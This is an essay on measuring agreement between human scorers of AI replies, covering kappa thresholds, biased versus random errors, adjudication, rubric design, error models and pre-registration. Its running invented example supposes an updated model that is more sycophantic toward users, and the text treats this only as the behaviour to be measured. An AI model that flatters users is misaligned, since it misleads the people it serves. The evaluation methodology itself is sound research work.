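A shared standard makes studies easier to compare. In 1996, Carletta complained in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* that researchers studying conversation were defending their judgements with several different statistics, none of them easy to interpret or compare. She urged them to adopt kappa, as content analysts had done. Setting a minimum level of agreement in advance also stops researchers from deciding that whatever value they get is good enough.

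Requiring a minimum level of agreement can also expose a vague rubric. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, argue that nobody should trust conclusions from coded data until the researchers have shown that the data are reliable. *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff's guide for users of a text-analysis program, gives as one reason that unreliable data leave researchers unsure what they are analysing.

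Low agreement is a problem even for a large, statistically significant effect. Suppose three scorers find the updated model 0.4 points more sycophantic than the old one, but single-scorer reliability is only 0.1. One scorer may be responding to praise, another to length and the third to exclamation marks. With enough replies, the researcher can be confident that the two versions differ in some way, but not that they differ in sycophancy.

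### Arguments against a fixed minimum

The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that the agreement a study needs depends on how researchers will use the scores. Comparing averages takes less agreement than judging single replies. A fixed minimum is also harder to meet when a behaviour is rare, because the same scorers then get a lower coefficient. The coefficient is uncertain too. The earlier kappa of 0.60, from 100 replies, had a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.76, which would range from "fair" to "excellent" under Cicchetti's labels.

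Cut-offs are therefore more useful as a warning than as a pass mark. A researcher who gets an alpha of 0.3 should find out why before interpreting the effect. The reason may be a vague rubric, a lenient scorer or a model that rarely misbehaved, and each affects the comparison differently.

### Why the pattern of errors matters more than their number

Reidsma and Carletta challenged the 0.8 rule in language research, where Carletta's earlier paper had helped establish it. In that field, people label pieces of text, and a program learns to predict the labels. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 examples, each with a known correct label from a set of five. They then added errors to imitate human labelling, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with 200 levels of error, giving kappas from 0 to 1.

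When the errors were random, they had little effect on what the network learned. Its real accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because some of its correct answers were compared with wrong test labels. In another set of simulations, the simulated labeller overused the rarest label. The network learned the same bias, and because the test labels shared it, some of the network's mistakes were counted as correct. Measured accuracy was then too high once kappa fell below a threshold, which was about 0.55 when the text strongly predicted the correct label but could be above 0.8 when the relationship was weak.

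The same reasoning applies to a difference between conditions, though no program has to learn anything. Suppose two scorers judge whether replies are sycophantic, and each makes random errors on 10% of the sycophantic replies and 10% of the others. If the true rates are 30% for the old model and 50% for the updated one, the scorers will find about 34% and 50%. In general, random errors multiply the difference by 1 minus the sum of the error rates for the two kinds of reply. Here that is 0.8, so a true difference of 20 points becomes 16.

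Now suppose both versions have a true sycophancy rate of 30%, but another 30% of the updated model's replies are warm without flattering anyone, compared with 10% of the old model's. A scorer who counts all of these warm replies as sycophantic will find rates of 60% for the updated model and 40% for the old one.

| Errors | True difference | Scorer 1 finds | Scorer 2 finds | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
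| Both scorers make random errors | 20 points | 16 points | 16 points | 0.63 |
| Only Scorer 1 counts warm replies | 0 | 20 points | 0 | 0.60 |
| Both scorers count warm replies | 0 | 20 points | 20 points | 1.00 |

The first two kappas are almost the same, and both are below 0.667. But the first pair of scorers would slightly understate a real effect, while the second pair would report an average difference of 10 points where none exists. The last pair agree perfectly but would report the largest false effect.

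Random errors can be much more common without hiding a large effect. If each scorer were wrong about 25% of replies, kappa would fall to 0.24, but the measured rates would still differ, at 40% and 50%. With 1,000 replies from each version, that difference would be more than four standard errors from zero even with only one scorer.

A difference in leniency between scorers can also create a false effect if they divide the work unevenly. Suppose two people divide the replies between them, and one is half a point more lenient. If the lenient scorer reads 70% of the updated model's replies and 30% of the old model's, leniency adds 0.35 points to the updated model's average and 0.15 to the old model's, creating a false effect of 0.2 points. The scorers' consistency ICC on replies they both scored could still be 0.89, assuming a real variance of 0.8 and a variance of 0.1 for all other errors.

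#### Looking for a pattern

*Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures for the two kinds of disagreement, to use alongside alpha. This division doesn't quite suit effect estimates, where the dangerous errors are those that affect one condition more than the other. Leniency, for example, is systematic but cancels out when every scorer reads every reply.

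Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two scorers' labels are related on only the items where they disagreed. They argue that the test should find no relationship if the disagreements have no pattern. This is not quite true, because two labels on a disputed item can never match, and this alone creates a relationship. The problem is worst with yes-or-no labels, since one scorer's yes always goes with the other's no.

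For a comparison between models, it is simpler to count how often each scorer alone says yes to each model's replies. In the random example, each scorer is the only one to say yes to about 9 of every 100 replies from each version. In the example of warm replies, Scorer 1 alone says yes to 10 of the old model's replies and 30 of the updated model's, and Scorer 2 never says yes alone. The increase from 10 to 30 equals the 20-point difference between the two scorers' effects. This count cannot detect the error in the last row of the table, because that error produces no disagreement.

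### Checking the effect itself

The most informative check is to calculate the effect separately for each scorer. The example Landis and Koch used for their labels shows how different the result can be from agreement on single cases. Two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. They chose the same class for only 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.21 and 0.30, respectively.

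| Diagnosis | New Orleans neurologist | Winnipeg neurologist |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 30% in Winnipeg, 12% in New Orleans: 18 points | 56% in Winnipeg, 16% in New Orleans: 40 points |
| Certain or probable | 61% in Winnipeg, 38% in New Orleans: 23 points | 81% in Winnipeg, 58% in New Orleans: 23 points |

When only diagnoses classed as certain are counted, both neurologists found a higher rate in Winnipeg, but one found more than twice the difference that the other did. When probable cases are included, they found the same difference, although the Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain or probable cases much more often in both cities. Landis and Koch tested the full set of classes and found that the gap between the neurologists differed between the two groups of patients. A reader could not have told from kappa alone which of these comparisons depended on the neurologist. Neither neurologist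 was blind, since each had examined the patients from his own city, so a shared expectation could have contributed to both differences.

#### The spread of the scorers' effects

Scorers' estimates will differ by chance, so the researcher needs to know how much spread to expect. In the invented study, the residual error has a standard deviation of 0.8 and each scorer reads replies to 100 prompts. Even if the update affected all three scorers' judgements equally, their estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.8/√100 = 0.08 points.

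Estimates of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 have a standard deviation of 0.3. The ratio of the variances is 0.3²/0.08² = 14, far above the 3.0 needed for significance at the 5% level, so these scorers really do differ about the effect. For estimates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the ratio is only 1.6, which chance could easily produce, though a low ratio doesn't prove that other people would agree.

#### Removing one scorer at a time

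The researcher can also recalculate the result without each scorer in turn. In the invented study, the effect is 0.25 without Scorer 1, 0.40 without Scorer 2 and 0.55 without Scorer 3. For a simple average, these figures add no information beyond the three individual estimates. The check is more useful when the result is a ranking or a median, because one scorer's influence is harder to see.

Recalculating the average effect without one scorer can show readers how much the result depends on that scorer. If five scorers each find an effect of 0.2 and a sixth finds 1.4, the average is 0.4, but it falls to 0.2 without the sixth. The researcher should report both averages and look at the replies that the sixth scorer judged differently from the others.

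#### A second panel

If three new people score the same replies blind, their average will rarely match the first panel's exactly. With the values from the invented study, the difference between two such panels has a standard deviation of about 0.18 points, so a second estimate of 0.2 would not contradict a first estimate of 0.4. The six scorers together give a better estimate than either panel alone.

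A second panel is most useful when its members have a different background from the first. Three small-business advisers, for example, might notice the false failure rate that the first three scorers missed in the restaurant reply. A large gap between the two panels' scores would be evidence of a shared mistake.

### Rewriting the rubric

When scorers disagree because the rubric is vague, the best fix is usually to rewrite it. But a clear rubric can still leave out what matters, and then scorers will agree on the wrong answer.

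In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to measure how much the content of a rubric matters. They collected 1,147 pairs of replies for which people had already chosen the better one. For each prompt, experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions without seeing either reply. Seven AI models then picked the better reply in each pair, once with rubrics they had written themselves and once with the experts' rubrics.

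The judges matched the human choice 47% to 60% of the time with their own rubrics and 73% to 85% of the time with the experts' rubrics. Every model improved by at least 22 percentage points. Having a model write more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four of its own rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32. Adding more of the experts' questions did help, raising Gemini 3 Flash from 75% with two questions to 85% with eight.

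Across five methods of producing rubrics, the models' rubrics included between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and most of the models' criteria matched none of the experts'. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric gave credit for asking for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic and so favoured a reply that assumed 3%.

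The gap is probably smaller for ordinary replies, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse reply was longer or better formatted. Without a rubric, one judge matched people only 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. The study also measured how often judges matched people's choices, not whether a good rubric helps human scorers agree with each other. Still, it shows that a detailed rubric can be badly wrong, which is a risk for human panels too.

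Rewriting the rubric can bias an effect if the researcher knows which changes would increase it. For example, scorers would agree almost perfectly under a rule that every exclamation mark counts as flattery, but the rule would also guarantee an effect if the updated model uses more exclamation marks. The safest approach is to revise the rubric using replies to other prompts, with the condition hidden. If the rubric changes after scoring has begun, scorers need to apply the new version to every reply, not only the disputed ones.

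### When several scores are defensible

Some disagreement remains even with a good rubric, because a reply can reasonably deserve more than one score. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, distinguish this from disagreement between people. A single person may think that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers, perhaps because the rubric is vague or the reply lacks context. If the form allows only one answer, that person has to choose, and the recorded score doesn't show that they found both reasonable.

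Even when a panel agrees perfectly, the effect it reports can depend on how its scorers treat arguable replies. Suppose 20% of the replies from both the old and updated models are clearly sycophantic, and another 10% of the old model's replies and 30% of the updated model's are arguable. A panel whose scorers all count arguable replies as sycophantic would find rates of 30% for the old model and 50% for the updated one, a difference of 20 points. A panel whose scorers all count them as not sycophantic would find 20% for both. Each panel would have a kappa of 1, but only the first would report a difference between the models.

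Guerdan and colleagues propose asking scorers to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In this example, the researcher could then report a difference of between 0 and 20 points, depending on how the analysis treats arguable replies. A reader who wants to catch all possible flattery would use the upper figure. If the form accepts only one answer, no analysis can recover this range, because many different patterns of doubt produce the same yeses and noes.

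The paper is mainly about choosing AI judges. It compared eight models on eleven rating tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small second to last when the researchers compared judges using single answers. When they allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions matched people's 30% less well than Mistral's.

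However, each person in these datasets gave only one answer, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who answered "no" would also have accepted "yes". They tried a range of values. The results show how badly the usual comparison could go wrong, but not how often it does. When the assumed rate was below about 0.2 to 0.3, comparing the full distribution of people's answers with the judge's worked nearly as well as the researchers' own method.

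Their simplest recommendation is to tell scorers what to do when in doubt, for example by adding a "maybe" option with a clear definition. Where that isn't possible, they suggest collecting all reasonable answers, at least for a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items with both a single answer and all reasonable answers were enough to correct the rest fairly well. Marking several answers may take scorers longer, though, and the method does not cover continuous scales.

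### Retraining and adjudication

More training can help scorers apply a rubric in the same way, but it can also teach them all the same mistake. If a trainer in the invented study persuades everyone to read exclamation marks as fawning, as Scorer 1 does, agreement will rise and the effect will move towards that scorer's 0.7. Persuading everyone to adopt Scorer 3's friendlier reading would also raise agreement, but it would move the effect towards 0.1. Unless the rubric specifies how to score exclamation marks, the trainer's choice of reading effectively determines the result.

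Krippendorff warns that agreement is deceptively high when scorers discuss the instructions, settle doubtful cases by consensus or receive thorough but undocumented training. Another team with the same written rubric could not then reproduce the scores. He also advises against choosing scorers who are close acquaintances or have an interest in the outcome, and says that two scorers may not be enough to represent everyone who will use the results.

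In *adjudication*, a third person or a discussion between the scorers settles each disagreement. This is useful when every reply needs one final score. When comparing averages, it often does more harm than good, because one adjudicator's habits can decide the result. In the earlier example, only Scorer 1 counted warm replies as sycophantic, and the scorers disagreed about 10 of the old model's replies and 30 of the updated model's. An adjudicator who always sided with Scorer 1 would produce a false difference of 20 points between the models, while one who always sided with Scorer 2 would produce no difference.

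Adjudicators usually see only the disputed replies, so they miss mistakes that both scorers made. If adjudication is necessary, the adjudicator should be blind to the condition and to who gave which score. The paper should calculate agreement and each scorer's effect from the scores before adjudication and report both, since the final scores don't show how much the scorers differed.

### Dropping scales, outputs or scorers

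Sterna and colleagues judged three of their scales too unreliable for further analysis. Dropping scales for this reason is reasonable if the researcher sets the rule before seeing the effects. Otherwise, the researcher can easily find fault with scales that gave an unwelcome result. If a study has five independent scales and no real effects, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level, and a researcher could then find reasons to drop the others.

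Even a rule set in advance can favour large effects. If the agreement coefficient is calculated from both conditions together, a difference between them raises it, so scales that show a large difference are more likely to pass, even if the difference is false. The rule should therefore use the coefficient within each condition.

Dropping disputed outputs is riskier, because people usually disagree about borderline replies, and one version may produce more of those. If all errors are random, dropping them does little harm. In the first example of random errors, keeping only the replies on which both scorers agreed would give approximately the true rates of 30% and 50%.

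Suppose the old model writes 20 obviously sycophantic replies in every 100 and 10 subtly sycophantic ones, while the updated model writes 20 obvious and 30 subtle ones. The true rates are 30% and 50%. If two scorers disagree about every subtle reply and the researcher drops them all, the rates become 20 out of 90 and 20 out of 70, or 22% and 29%. The difference falls from 20 points to 6 because the update increased only the subtle replies, which the researcher dropped.

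Removing an unusual scorer can distort the effect just as much. Without Scorer 3, the invented study's effect would rise from 0.40 to 0.55. Disagreement with the other scorers is not a sufficient reason to exclude someone. A better test is to mix in control replies whose correct scores are beyond dispute and see whether the scorer gets them wrong.

### Modelling the scorers' errors

Statistical models can adjust for scorers' errors without discarding data. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each scorer's error rates even when nobody knows the correct labels. For a yes-or-no question, these rates are how often the scorer misses a true yes and how often the scorer wrongly says yes.

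The calculation starts from a provisional answer for each reply, such as the majority vote. It uses these answers to estimate each scorer's error rates, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each reply deserves a yes, giving more weight to accurate scorers. It repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

The number of scorers limits what the model can estimate. Two scorers' answers to a yes-or-no question form a table of four cells, which gives three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the true rate of yeses and two error rates per scorer. Three scorers give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough. Two scorers can also be enough if the study has two conditions with different true rates, because there are then six numbers for six unknowns. But this works only if each scorer's error rates are the same in both conditions, which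 is often in doubt.

When that assumption is wrong, the correction can enlarge a false effect. Suppose both versions have a true rate of 30%, and scorers miss 10% of the sycophantic replies from each. They wrongly say yes to 10% of the old model's harmless replies but to 20% of the updated model's, because it writes more warmly. They would measure rates of 34% and 41%, a false difference of 7 points. A correction that assumes a single false-alarm rate of 15% would change these to 25.3% and 34.7%, a difference of about 9 points.

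The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that each reply has one correct label and that scorers' mistakes are independent. If two of three scorers share a misconception, the model may treat them as accurate and the third as careless, and so give the least weight to the only scorer who was right.

For graded scales, researchers often use a *many-facet Rasch model*. Sachdeva and Boudol's model of hateful-comment ratings, which includes a term for each scorer's severity, is one. These models help most when scorers read different but overlapping sets of outputs, because they can adjust a severe scorer's scores. In a crossed study, severity already cancels out of the comparison, so the model changes the effect estimate much less.

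Adjusting for severity does not remove scorer-by-condition variation. A basic Rasch model assumes that a scorer is equally severe with both versions, so a scorer who is harsh only on the updated model will still bias the effect estimate. The researcher can add a term that lets severity differ by condition. With three scorers, the term shows how far the scorers differ from one another, but not whether all three are too harsh on the updated model.

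### What to decide before scoring begins

Every repair gives the researcher choices that could change the estimated effect. The main protection is to make those choices before anyone scores the study's outputs.

| Decision | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Rubric | The final wording, after testing it on replies to other prompts |
| Training | The materials, the practice replies and who leads the sessions |
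| Agreement | The coefficient, the value that will trigger a repair, and the repair |
| Adjudication | Who decides, which replies they see, and whether the main result uses their scores |
| Exclusions | Grounds for dropping a scale, output or scorer that do not depend on the effect |
| Error model | The model, and whether error rates may differ between conditions |
| Second panel | Whether to recruit one regardless of the first result, and how to combine the scores |

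The last row matters because a researcher might recruit a second panel only after a disappointing result. If there is no real effect and each panel has an independent 5% chance of finding one, a researcher who tries a second panel whenever the first finds nothing, and reports only the panel that found an effect, will report a false effect nearly 10% of the time.

In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) set out an unusually strict plan for testing whether AI models treat different groups in Iraq fairly. They published their hypotheses, exclusion rules and statistical tests before running any model, and promised to record every later change with its date, reason and effect. One part of the test compares the quality of replies when only the group mentioned changes, such as the province a person comes from. They declined to register a hypothesis for this part because it needs human scorers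 and a rubric that did not exist yet. They will first register the rubric, a set of practice replies and a minimum level of agreement.

They also had to repair a faulty scoring process. Before using their test prompts, both of them reviewed 25 groups of prompts for defects. On his first attempt, the second reviewer accepted nine groups while also marking defects in them, which the review form should not have allowed. They rebuilt the form so that a group passed only if every answer was satisfactory, and he repeated the review.

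After the repair, the two reviewers gave the same verdict on 19 of the 25 groups (76%). Kappa was still −0.06, because both thought nearly every group needed correction, so they would have failed a fixed minimum for kappa. The individual checks were more informative, with the reviewers agreeing completely on several structural defects, such as missing translations, but often disagreeing about whether a prompt sounded natural.

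Alseelawi and Aljumaily report both attempts and explain what they changed, so readers can judge the revision. The same person reviewed the same prompts both times and may have remembered them, so the second attempt was not a completely fresh test. In a study of an effect, new scorers should apply the revised rubric, and researchers should report the effect from both rounds. If the effect appears only after the revision, readers need to know whether the new rubric measures the behaviour better or merely redefines it.
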